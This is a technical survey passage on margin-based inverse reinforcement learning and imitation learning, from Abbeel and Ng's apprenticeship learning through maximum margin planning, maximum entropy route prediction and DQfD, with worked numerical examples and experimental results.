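Strict inequalities are a problem when the expert is inconsistent. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker describe animals in behavioural experiments that pursue one subgoal after another, so no single reward makes all their actions optimal and the programme is likely to return a reward of zero. They split the recording where the subgoal changes and fit a separate reward to each part, with inequalities only for the states the animal visited in that part.

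For large state spaces, Ng and Russell instead allowed violations but penalised them. As Fischer (2012) describes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a gap of x adds x to the objective if it is positive and 2x if it is negative. The objective's slope with respect to a gap is therefore 2 below zero and 1 above it. Unlike the slope of a hinge loss, it never falls to zero, so only a limit on the size of the feature weights keeps the reward finite.

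### From one expert to a growing list of rivals

The programme for the small grid needs the expert's action in every state. For the more realistic case of a few recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell compared the expert's estimated value with the values of a growing list of other policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this idea into an algorithm with a convergence guarantee.

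They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, w · φ(s), such as whether the car is in the right lane. The *feature expectations* of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t)].

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). For the delivery robot, the features can count squares, so μ is the list of average visits from the first example, (3.2, 0.4, 1). If a learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, its value differs from the expert's by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the true weights.

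The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ₁.
2. Find the weights w and the margin t that maximise t, subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_i + t for every policy i found so far and ‖w‖ ≤ 1. Here μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, add its feature expectations to the list and return to step 2.

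Step 2 is a quadratic programme, the same one a support vector machine solves when the expert is the only example of one class and all the policies found so far form the other.

When the algorithm stops, for each possible w at least one policy on the list has a value within ε of the expert's, but no single policy is guaranteed to be close under every w. A designer can inspect the list and choose one policy, or mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. A second quadratic programme finds the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's, μ_E, and they lie within ε of μ_E.

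### A maximum margin is a fixed margin in other units

Suppose there are two features and μ_E − μ₁ = (2, −1) for the first policy. The weights that maximise the margin subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 point along this difference, so w = (2, −1)/√5 and the margin is √5, or about 2.24.

With the margin fixed at 1, the shortest w that achieves it is w = (2, −1)/5, which has length 1/√5. It has the same direction as the previous w, so it ranks all behaviour identically.

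This holds for any number of policies, as long as some weights give a positive margin. If unit-length weights w achieve the largest margin t, then w/t has a margin of 1 and a length of 1/t. No shorter vector could have a margin of 1, because scaling it to unit length would give a margin above t. Maximising the margin with bounded weights therefore gives the same solution, up to scale, as fixing the margin and minimising the length of the weights.

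### The margin vanishes as the learner improves

The equivalence no longer holds once the learner succeeds. Continuing the example, suppose the optimal policy under the first reward has μ_E − μ₂ = (−1, 1). This policy scores higher than the expert under that reward, so the weights have to change. Suppose also the next round produces a policy with μ_E − μ₃ = (0, −1).

| Policies found so far | Largest margin with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | Shortest w with a margin of 1 | Length of that w |
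|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.28 | (2, 3) | 3.61 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | none | – |

The largest margin is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list. With two policies, that mixture uses policy 1 for 5/13 of the trips and policy 2 for the rest. With all three, using policy 1 for a quarter of the trips, policy 2 for half and policy 3 for a quarter matches the expert exactly. The average of the expert's three gaps with those weights is then zero for every w, so the gaps cannot all be positive.

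A fixed margin of 1 therefore requires ever larger weights as the learner approaches the expert, and no weights can satisfy it once the learner matches the expert. One option is to allow violations but penalise them, as a hinge loss does. But if the hinge losses of the three policies are weighted by their shares of the matching mixture, the lowest possible average is 1, and w = 0 attains it. Zero reward is then optimal again, this time because the mixture already matches the expert. Maximum margin planning (2006) also allows violations, and it requires a smaller margin over behaviour close to the demonstration.

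If the entropy temperature were fixed, the eightfold growth in the weights between the first two rows of the table would make the policy much less random just as it came close to the expert. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming that step 4 returns an exactly optimal policy, because the length of w doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

### Convergence, with and without the quadratic programme

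Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler *projection* version of the algorithm, which replaces the quadratic programme with a short formula. It keeps a single running mixture with feature expectations μ̄. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. It then sets w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖w‖. In the example, after two policies, it gives the same direction for w as the quadratic programme, but the length of w shrinks from 2.24 to 0.28 as the learner improves.

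They prove that with features between 0 and 1, both versions reach t ≤ ε within

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The reason is geometric. The new policy is optimal for a reward that points from the current mixture towards the expert, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. Some mixture of the old and the new must then be closer to the expert, by a factor that the proof bounds. Of the four properties called stability, this is convergence of the optimisation, and it concerns the distance to the expert. The weights can keep changing: in the example, the weight on the second feature was negative in the first round and positive in the second.

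The iteration bound is very loose. Abbeel and Ng tested the maximum-margin and projection versions on 128 × 128 grids divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region and rewards in about a tenth of them. After rescaling by 1 − γ, the average distance to the expert's feature expectations fell below 0.04 within 30 iterations, whereas the formula in the proof gives a bound of about 420,000 iterations for 64 features and that distance. The projection version converged slightly faster than the maximum-margin version, so convergence does not depend on finding the largest margin in every round.

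In a second test on these grids, they varied the number of demonstrations. Their algorithm needed far fewer trajectories to approach the expert's performance than three methods that copied the expert's actions. One of these methods repeated the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere. The comparison favours learning a reward over copying actions, but it provides little evidence about margins. The algorithm could also plan with an exact model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use.

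The other experiment used a highway simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The table gives the feature expectations and the weights that produced the chosen policy. For the lanes, the feature expectations are shares of driving time.

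| Feature | Nice: driver | Nice: learner | Nice: weight | Nasty: driver | Nasty: learner | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Middle lane | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.008 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.032 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.058 |

The learner matched the nice driver closely but the nasty driver less so, spending noticeably less time in the middle lane than the nasty driver did. The collision weights have sensible signs, although the theory does not guarantee anything about individual weights. Abbeel and Ng could not measure how well the learner performed because no one had specified a true reward for these styles.

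### The reward as a classifier

The weights need not resemble the expert's true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an Arbital post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, interprets them as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far. The learner then searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Adversarial imitation learning later built on this contest between learner and classifier.

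This reading explains why step 2 keeps the whole list of past policies. If it used only the latest one, the algorithm in the example would alternate between policies 1 and 2 forever. Policy 1 would lead to weights along (2, −1), for which policy 2 is the best of the three, and policy 2 would lead to weights along (−1, 1), for which policy 1 is the best. The margin would be comfortable every time, so requiring a larger margin over the latest policy would not prevent the oscillation, whereas keeping the earlier policies does.

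Christiano also describes a case in which the method fails. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. Collecting stars perfectly separates the human from all the learner's attempts, so the classifier may rely on it. The learner then tries to collect stars it cannot get and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. The guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes a learner that can optimise any weighted sum of the features at least as well as the expert. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars, so that the next classifier has to use something else.

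### When the learner could beat the expert

Matching the expert's feature expectations guarantees that the learner performs almost as well as the expert, but also prevents it from performing much better. Syed and Schapire (2007) raised this objection in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* and changed the problem to remove this upper limit.

An expert might have feature expectations of 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while a learner reaches 0.7 and 0.6. If both features are good, the learner is better whatever their relative importance. But Abbeel and Ng's programme can find a margin of 0.22 in the expert's favour by giving both features negative weights. The resulting reward would push the learner to become slower and less safe.

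Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. They restrict w to non-negative weights that add up to 1 and look for the policy, or mixture of policies, ψ that solves

v* = max_ψ min_w [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

This is a zero-sum game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the reward that minimises that policy's advantage over the expert. The value v* is never negative, because an optimal policy for any fixed reward is at least as good as the expert, and the order of play does not affect the value, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v* under every allowed reward. No allowed reward then gives the expert a positive margin, so a loss that required one would penalise the learner for outperforming the expert.

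Their algorithm keeps one weight per feature. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then scales the weights down, most of all on the features where that policy is furthest ahead of the expert. This shifts relative weight to the features on which the learner does worst. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection version. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) solved the problem as a single linear programme, which was up to a hundred times faster and produced one ordinary policy instead of a mixture.

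Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection version in a driving simulator, using features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm also had 1.1, while Syed and Schapire's drove equally fast with 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second and 8 departures from the road. The projection algorithm matched both figures. Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures, and it behaved the same way without any expert demonstrations.

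That last result shows that the improvement comes from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, so that any gain on one is a loss on the other. If every feature is paired with its negative, v* falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert, including the expert's collisions.

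## Maximum margin planning: larger margins for larger mistakes

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares the expert with a growing list of policies and looks for the same margin over all of them. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) compares each demonstration with every possible path at once and requires a larger margin over paths that differ more from the demonstration. Its aim was to teach outdoor robots to choose routes. Such a robot turns its sensor readings into a map of costs and searches for the lowest-cost path. Engineers usually tune the conversion from readings to costs by hand. Learning it from demonstrated paths is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because a cost is a negative reward.

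### Why one constant is awkward for whole paths

Suppose a person demonstrates a path of 100 squares along a road. One alternative leaves the demonstrated path for a single square, and another cuts across 50 squares of marsh. A fixed margin of 1 requires the demonstration to score at least 1 point higher than each. For the first alternative, a single demonstrated square must be worth a whole point more than its neighbour, even if both have the same surface. For the second, if the paths are equally long, an average difference of 0.02 per square is enough. The fixed margin therefore requires a larger difference per square for the smaller mistake.

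Ratliff and colleagues set the margin for each path equal to a *planning loss*, L, that adds up along the path. The simplest version counts the squares the path visits that the teacher did not. The demonstration must beat the first alternative by 1 and the second by 50, so this loss-scaled margin amounts to a fixed margin for every mistaken square. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the count, so that squares close to the demonstrated path add less to the loss than distant ones. A designer can also raise the planning loss of places the robot should avoid, which requires a wider margin over any path through them.

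Scaling the margin also removes part of the conflict that a fixed margin creates when the learner matches the expert. If the learner reproduces the demonstrated path, its planning loss is zero, so the demonstration doesn't need a higher reward. The conflict remains for a path that has the same features as the demonstration but visits different squares, because every linear reward function gives both paths the same total reward while the required margin is positive.

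### Planning with the loss added

Let μᵢ(y) be the feature totals of path y on map i, yᵢ the demonstrated path and w the reward weights. Maximum margin planning minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

subject to w · μᵢ(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · μᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every demonstration i and every path y. The *slack* ζᵢ is the amount by which training may miss the margin on demonstration i, at a price. The norm penalty again fixes the scale of the reward.

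The number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map, but only the path with the largest right-hand side matters. At the minimum, the slack equals the worst violation, so the problem becomes

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxᵧ ( w · μᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y) ) − w · μᵢ(yᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Each bracket is a hinge loss against the path that most violates the margin. It is never negative, because the demonstrated path is one of the candidates and has a planning loss of zero. The 2006 paper also allows each demonstration to be weighted to correct for its length, and allows the slack to be squared.

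Training repeats four steps:

1. Add each square's planning loss to its reward, which makes squares off the demonstrated path more attractive.
2. Run an ordinary planner on the altered map to find the best path, y*.
3. Subtract the demonstration's features from those of y*, average over the demonstrations and add λw. The result, g, is a *subgradient*, which replaces the gradient where the objective has a kink.
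4. Replace w with w − αg, where α is the step size. If the planner needs positive costs, adjust any weights that would make a cost negative.

Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009), in *Learning to Search*, compare the first step to a handicap, because a learner that finds the right path on the altered map should find it more easily on the real one. The step works because the planning loss adds up square by square, just as the reward does. A fixed margin for each whole path can't be divided among squares, so the planner would have to search separately for the best path other than the demonstrated one.

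### Three steps on a small grid

On a small grid, a teacher drives six squares by road instead of four squares over grass. The two features count road and grass squares, so the teacher's path has features (6, 0) and the grass path has features (0, 4). The grass path visits four squares that the teacher did not, so its margin is 4.

Suppose that both weights start at −1, with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The road path has a return of −6. The grass path has a return of −4, which rises to 0 when the planner adds the planning loss, so the planner chooses grass. The subgradient is (0, 4) − (6, 0) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (−6.1, 3.9). The step changes the weights to (−0.695, −1.195), which reduces the penalty for road squares and increases it for grass squares.

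| Steps taken | Weights (road, grass) | Return by road | Return by grass | Gap | Grass with loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.00, −1.00) | −6.00 | −4.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | (−0.70, −1.20) | −4.17 | −4.78 | 0.61 | −0.78 |
| 2 | (−0.39, −1.39) | −2.35 | −5.56 | 3.21 | −1.56 |
| 3 | (−0.09, −1.58) | −0.54 | −6.33 | 5.79 | −2.33 |

After one step, the robot would already take the road. Without the planning loss, the comparison between the paths would then stop changing the weights, leaving a gap of only 0.61. With the loss, the planner still picks grass on the altered map until the third step. From then on, only the norm penalty changes the weights, shrinking both by 0.5% per step until the gap falls below 4 and the planner picks grass again.

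### Convergence and regret

Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a constant step size α ≤ 1/λ, the weights approach the minimum at a linear rate, meaning that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per step, until they are within

√(αC²/λ) ≤ C/λ

of it. Here C is a bound on the length of the subgradients near the minimum. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the weights converge to the minimum itself, but more slowly. The objective can rise from one step to the next in either case.

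Stability here means convergence, and it comes from the norm penalty, which gives the objective a single minimum. The same argument would work with a fixed margin. The guarantee can also be weak. On the small grid, C is about 7, so the weights could end up about 5 away from the minimum, although every weight vector in the table is shorter than 2.

The second result concerns a learner that receives maps one at a time, plans a path on each and then sees the correct path. It assumes that the features of each state have a length of at most 1, and that some weights w* would, in hindsight, have met every margin on every map. Over n maps, the total planning loss is then at most

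(1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖w*‖².

For the best choice of λ, the paper gives the bound as ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)). Substituting that λ gives twice this amount, but the growth with n is the same. If ‖w*‖ = 10, the published formula limits the average to 0.89 mistaken squares per map over 1,000 maps and 0.11 over 100,000. The paper omits the proof for lack of space.

Ratliff and colleagues note that if all wrong paths had the same margin, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map. This is their main theoretical argument for scaling the margin with the loss instead of fixing it. When no weights meet every margin, they offer a weaker guarantee that compares the learner's loss with that of the best available weights.

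### From satellite images to field tests

In their first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes and used the classes, with smoothed copies, as features. They drew a single path along a road, and the planner learned to follow roads in another part of the image. When they drew a path through trees instead, it learned to stay under the trees.

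The second experiment used features from a helicopter's laser scans, and the learned routes mostly kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move, which was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor paths. At 85%, it would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time if its errors were independent. A third method learned costs from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost, and it also planned worse than maximum margin planning, despite receiving more explicit information.

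A linear reward works only if an engineer supplies suitable features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost, which extends the method to nonlinear costs. It uses *boosting*, which builds a complicated function by adding simple ones, each fitted to the corrections still needed. MMPBoost was slow because it had to run the linear algorithm inside each round to keep the costs positive.

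*Learning to Search* replaced it with a simpler family of algorithms called LEARCH. In each round, LEARCH labels the squares on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1, and fits a regression model to these labels. LEARCH then adds the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost, so the cost is always positive and can vary over a much wider range. In one test with only smoothed greyscale images as features, the linear method's costs varied so little that the robot took the shortest route. A version of LEARCH that used a linear function for the logarithm of the cost learned the teacher's behaviour within six rounds.

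The range of costs also affected which margins were usable. When Ratliff and colleagues taught a four-legged robot where to place its feet, they set the planning loss to half the squared distance from the teacher's foothold, divided by a constant. This loss worked with LEARCH's exponentiated costs, but an earlier version without them had generalised only when the planning loss stayed between 0 and 1.

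The largest tests used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. LEARCH learned a cost map for about 60 km² from satellite images and paths a person drew. On separate validation paths, its average planning loss was 0.551, compared with 0.675 for a map engineers tuned by hand. Crusher also drove two courses with each kind of map. Its onboard sensors, far more detailed than the satellite images, provided an independent estimate of the risk.

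| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. LEARCH maps later guided it for more than 600 km of monitored field tests. These results show that the method as a whole works on real terrain, but neither paper includes a run with a fixed margin or without the planning loss, so the margin's contribution is unknown.

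### What slack can absorb

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that maximum margin planning has serious drawbacks when no reward makes the demonstration both optimal and much better than every alternative. They expect this to happen often, because people act imperfectly and because a planner's map may omit things that influenced them. The regret bound, by contrast, assumes that some weights meet every margin. The method uses slack to handle cases where none do.

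Slack copes well with a minority of mistakes. Suppose that seven of ten drivers on the small grid take the road and three take the grass. A road demonstration has a hinge loss of 4 − Δ until the gap Δ in favour of the road reaches 4. A grass demonstration has a loss of 6 + Δ, because the road path contains six squares that its driver did not visit. The average is

0.7 × (4 − Δ) + 0.3 × (6 + Δ) = 4.6 − 0.4Δ,

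which falls until Δ = 4 and rises afterwards. With a weak enough norm penalty, the road therefore wins by its full margin, as it would if all ten drivers had taken it.

Slack doesn't stop a flawed demonstration from distorting the costs. Suppose a person drives 12 squares around an obstacle where 10 would have been enough, and every square is grass with cost c. The demonstration costs 12c and the shorter path 10c, so no positive c makes the demonstration the lowest-cost path. Its hinge loss is L + 2c, where L is the planning loss of the shorter path, and every training step pushes c towards zero. In an example from *Learning to Search*, one such path lowers the cost of grass so much that the planner can no longer reproduce a second demonstration that it could otherwise have matched. Squared slack, which Ratliff and colleagues used in the 2006 experiments, increases the distortion because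 the push grows with the size of the violation.

LEARCH has two remedies. The first rescales the visit counts of the planned and demonstrated paths to the same length before comparing them. In the example with 12 squares of grass, the counts then cancel and c does not change. The second treats the demonstrated path as approximate and compares the planned path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the demonstration. Both reduced the planning loss on validation paths in the satellite-image task, as long as the corridor was not too wide. But the corridor can give the objective several local minima, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

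### Three routes and no majority

A majority is easy to find when there are two routes. With three or more, the most popular route may have less than half of the drivers, and the hinge loss can then fail even with unlimited data. Suppose that three routes of ten squares each share no squares, and that 40% of drivers take route A, 30% take B and 30% take C. Each wrong route has a planning loss of 10. If A leads the other two by a gap of a, between 0 and 10, the average hinge loss is

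0.4 × (10 − a) + 0.6 × (10 + a) = 10 + 0.2a.

The average loss is lowest at a = 0. Giving B or C a lead, or giving them different scores from each other, also raises the loss, so the best scores are equal and the planner might return any of the three routes. If 60% of drivers took A and 20% took each of the others, the average loss would be 10 − 0.2a and A would lead by the full margin of 10.

A training loss is *consistent* if minimising it with unlimited data and unrestricted scores also gives the best predictions. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, study when the general form of this hinge loss has the property. With more than two possible outputs, they prove that it can be consistent only if the planning loss L is a distance and satisfies a strict geometric condition. For any three outputs, there must be an output z, possibly one of the three,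 that lies exactly between each pair:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the other two pairs.

The three separate routes have no such z, but any three ratings on a line do, because the middle rating lies between the other two. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for all distances along a line or a branching tree. The squared distance that LEARCH used for footholds fails the condition because it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

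The same work also shows that if L is any distance and one output has a probability of at least one half, minimising the hinge loss gives the right prediction. In general, scaling the margin by the size of the mistake does not remove the need for a majority. *Learning to Search* stresses that its objective is an upper bound on the planning loss, but Nowak-Vila and colleagues warn that this bound is usually far from tight. In the example with 40% of drivers on A, the hinge loss can't fall below 10, although always predicting A has an average planning loss of 6.

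They propose a corrected loss, the *restricted-max-margin* loss, which is consistent in this example. It is not yet an easy replacement for planners, because nobody knows whether the search it requires is efficient for particular planning problems. Another alternative, the max-min-margin loss, is consistent for every L but no longer reduces to a support vector machine when there are two outputs.

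### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues use no margin. Their maximum entropy model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(reward) and chooses weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. Training compares the demonstration's features with an average over many paths, whereas maximum margin planning compares them with those of only the best path on the altered map. For the three routes, given a flexible enough reward, the model would score A above the others by log(4/3), or about 0.29, and reproduce the drivers' percentages.

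They compared the methods on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After cleaning the data, they trained each method on 20% of the trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. The table gives the average share of a trip's distance on which the predicted route matched the driver's, and the percentage of trips for which this share was at least 90%. In the action-based model, the probability of each turn depends on the best route that follows it.

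| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning improved on the fastest route but came last among the learned models. The action-based model in the table also predicts a single lowest-cost route, so its lead over maximum margin planning must come from how it learned the costs. This fits the objection about imperfect drivers, though the experiment did not vary how consistent the drivers were.

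*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) repeated the comparison on a far larger scale, with 110 million training trips. The main tests covered nine metropolitan areas and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. The researchers trained their version of maximum margin planning in the style of LEARCH and tried margin terms of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They also introduced a hybrid called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which considers many paths for the first few steps and follows the single best path after that. For car journeys, the percentages of correct routes were as follows.

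| Reward model | Maximum margin planning | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| One reward per road segment | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Network plus segment rewards | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

Choosing the fastest route was correct 40.3% of the time, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. Maximum margin planning with a linear or neural-network reward scored slightly lower than that, even though all the learned models started from these penalties. It did better for mopeds and scooters, where the linear version scored 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for the hand-tuned penalties and 49.1% for maximum entropy.

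Maximum margin planning trailed maximum entropy by the least, 0.7 percentage points, when every road segment had its own reward. With 360,000 test trips, this difference is about six times its standard error. Segment rewards can account for local habits that general features miss, which may leave fewer demonstrations that no reward can explain. But adding a neural network to them widened the deficit to 3.3 points, so flexibility alone does not remove it. Trips without a majority route may be another cause, since even the best model predicted only about half of the routes exactly.

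Maximum margin planning did have an advantage in numerical stability. The maximum entropy model must sum over infinitely many paths, including paths with loops. When rewards get too close to zero, this sum diverges and the training loss becomes infinite. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that this caused large spikes in the loss, which the researchers controlled through careful initialisation, learning rates and stopping rules. Maximum margin planning provably cannot fail in this way, because it needs only one best path for each demonstration. The Bayesian method and RHIP with a finite horizon also avoid the problem without a margin, so the protection comes from the planner.

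## Margins between action values in learning from demonstrations

Maximum margin planning needs a map and a planner. A learner with neither can apply the same kind of loss to single decisions, by requiring the demonstrated action in each state to be worth at least m more than any other action. Write Q(s, a) for the learned value of action a in state s, and a_E for the demonstrator's action. The loss is

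J_E = max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where l is 0 for the demonstrated action and m for every other. This is a hinge loss against the highest-valued rival, and it reaches zero once the demonstrated action leads all the others by m. The margin can be a single constant here because the loss compares individual actions, and not paths that may contain one mistake or fifty. The methods below share this loss and differ in what else they require of Q.

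### Scores that imply a reward

With no other requirement, training on J_E is behavioural cloning with a classifier. The scores in one state then have nothing to do with those in the next. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, connect them with an algorithm called RCAL. It relies on the fact that any set of scores is the set of optimal action values for some reward, which the Bellman equation recovers:

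R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. RCAL adds a penalty on the average absolute size of this reward, because Piot and colleagues assume that the true reward is zero almost everywhere. The penalty doesn't depend on which action was right, so RCAL can also learn from transitions that a random policy produced.

On its own, the penalty would drive all scores to zero, which implies a reward of zero, the same trivial solution that was a problem in inverse reinforcement learning. If the penalty is weak enough, the margin prevents this, because equal scores incur a loss of m in every demonstrated state.

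Piot and colleagues set m = 1 and compared RCAL with the same margin classifier without the penalty, on a simulated highway and on randomly generated decision problems. On the random problems, RCAL performed only slightly better than the other classifier when it had only the expert's transitions. With 100 short random trajectories added, it performed much better, and its results varied little between datasets. Both classifiers had the same margin, so this consistency came from the penalty.

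### Adding real rewards

Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, used the margin in a setting where the environment does supply rewards. Their algorithm, Approximate Policy Iteration with Demonstrations (APID), alternates between two steps. It estimates the action values of the current policy, then switches to the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. The first step minimises

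Bellman error + λ × (complexity of Q) + α × (average hinge loss with a margin of 1).

The Bellman error measures how far the values are from satisfying the Bellman equation on recorded transitions. When α = 0, the demonstrations have no effect, and as α grows without limit, the step becomes classification.

Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Bellman error after each estimation step. The bound includes a term equal to 2α times the average of max(0, 1 − true action gap) over the demonstrated states. If the true value of the demonstrated action is only 0.2 higher than that of the next best action in every one of these states, this term is 1.6α, however much data the learner has. The bound shrinks towards zero only if α does too, so the guarantee of accurate values depends on phasing out the margin as the learner gathers experience.

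The margin loss helped a lot when there was little experience to learn from. Kim and colleagues tested APID on a simulated car that had to reach and hold a target speed, giving it 15 correct demonstrations and averaging the results over 10 runs. Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), a comparable algorithm that makes no special use of demonstrations, earned less reward on average and varied much more between runs. In another test, the expert acted at random half the time. Kim and colleagues cut the weight of each demonstration from 1 to 0.01 but left the margin at 1, and APID still learned a good policy.

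In another test, a wheeled robot received a single demonstration of a route around boxes and a couch. After about 18 minutes of training with APID, it drove the route in 36.1 seconds, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. Neither LSPI nor a classifier trained on the demonstration reached the goal. These tests show the value of combining demonstrations with rewards, but they don't compare the margin with another way of using the demonstrations.

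*Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) points out a conflict in APID. The estimation step should estimate the values of the *current* policy, which may be nothing like the expert's early in training. The expert's action can have a low value under that policy if the agent will make mistakes straight afterwards. The margin forces that value up anyway, which makes the estimate wrong and may slow learning. Piot and colleagues instead fit the values of the best possible policy, under which a good expert's actions have the highest values.

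That removes the conflict over the order of the actions but not the size of the gap, since the best action's value may exceed the next best by less than 1. In Piot and colleagues' experiments, the new method matched APID on random decision problems and clearly beat it on the highway problem. They attribute the highway result to APID having too many features (3,645) for the small dataset, so that result is weak evidence about the conflict.

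### Why untried actions need holding down

The loss from that paper became one part of *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), usually shortened to DQfD. Its agent plays Atari games with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a value for each of 18 actions. Training combines four losses:

1. The one-step loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the Bellman target, r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward received.
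2. The ten-step loss does the same with ten observed rewards before the maximum, which carries information back along a trajectory faster.
3. The margin loss is J_E with m = 0.8.
4. A small penalty on the squared weights of the network discourages overfitting.

The first three loss terms have equal weight. The agent trains on demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates and then starts to play, mixing its own experience with the demonstrations. The margin loss applies throughout, but only to the demonstrations.

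The margin is needed because the Bellman target takes a maximum over action values. Suppose the network assigns 5.0 to the demonstrated action and 5.3 and 4.6 to two others. The demonstrations don't include the other two actions in this state, so their values come only from the random initial weights and the network's generalisation. The maximum still selects 5.3. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the previous step becomes 5.25 when it should be 4.95, and the error spreads to earlier states. An agent that was already playing would soon try the overvalued action and correct its value, but pre-training has no data that can correct it.

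The margin loss adds 0.8 to the values of the two rival actions, 5.3 and 4.6, giving 6.1 and 5.4. It then subtracts the demonstrated action's value, 5.0, from the larger of these, which gives 1.1. A training step lowers the 5.3 and raises the 5.0. Observed rewards constrain the value of the demonstrated action but not that of the rival, so the losses can all be satisfied with the demonstrated action at 5.0 and the rival at 4.2. The maximum then selects the demonstrated action, for which there is data.

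If the agent were trained with the margin loss alone, the values it learned for successive states would be unrelated, as in plain classification, so it could not go on improving them by reinforcement learning.

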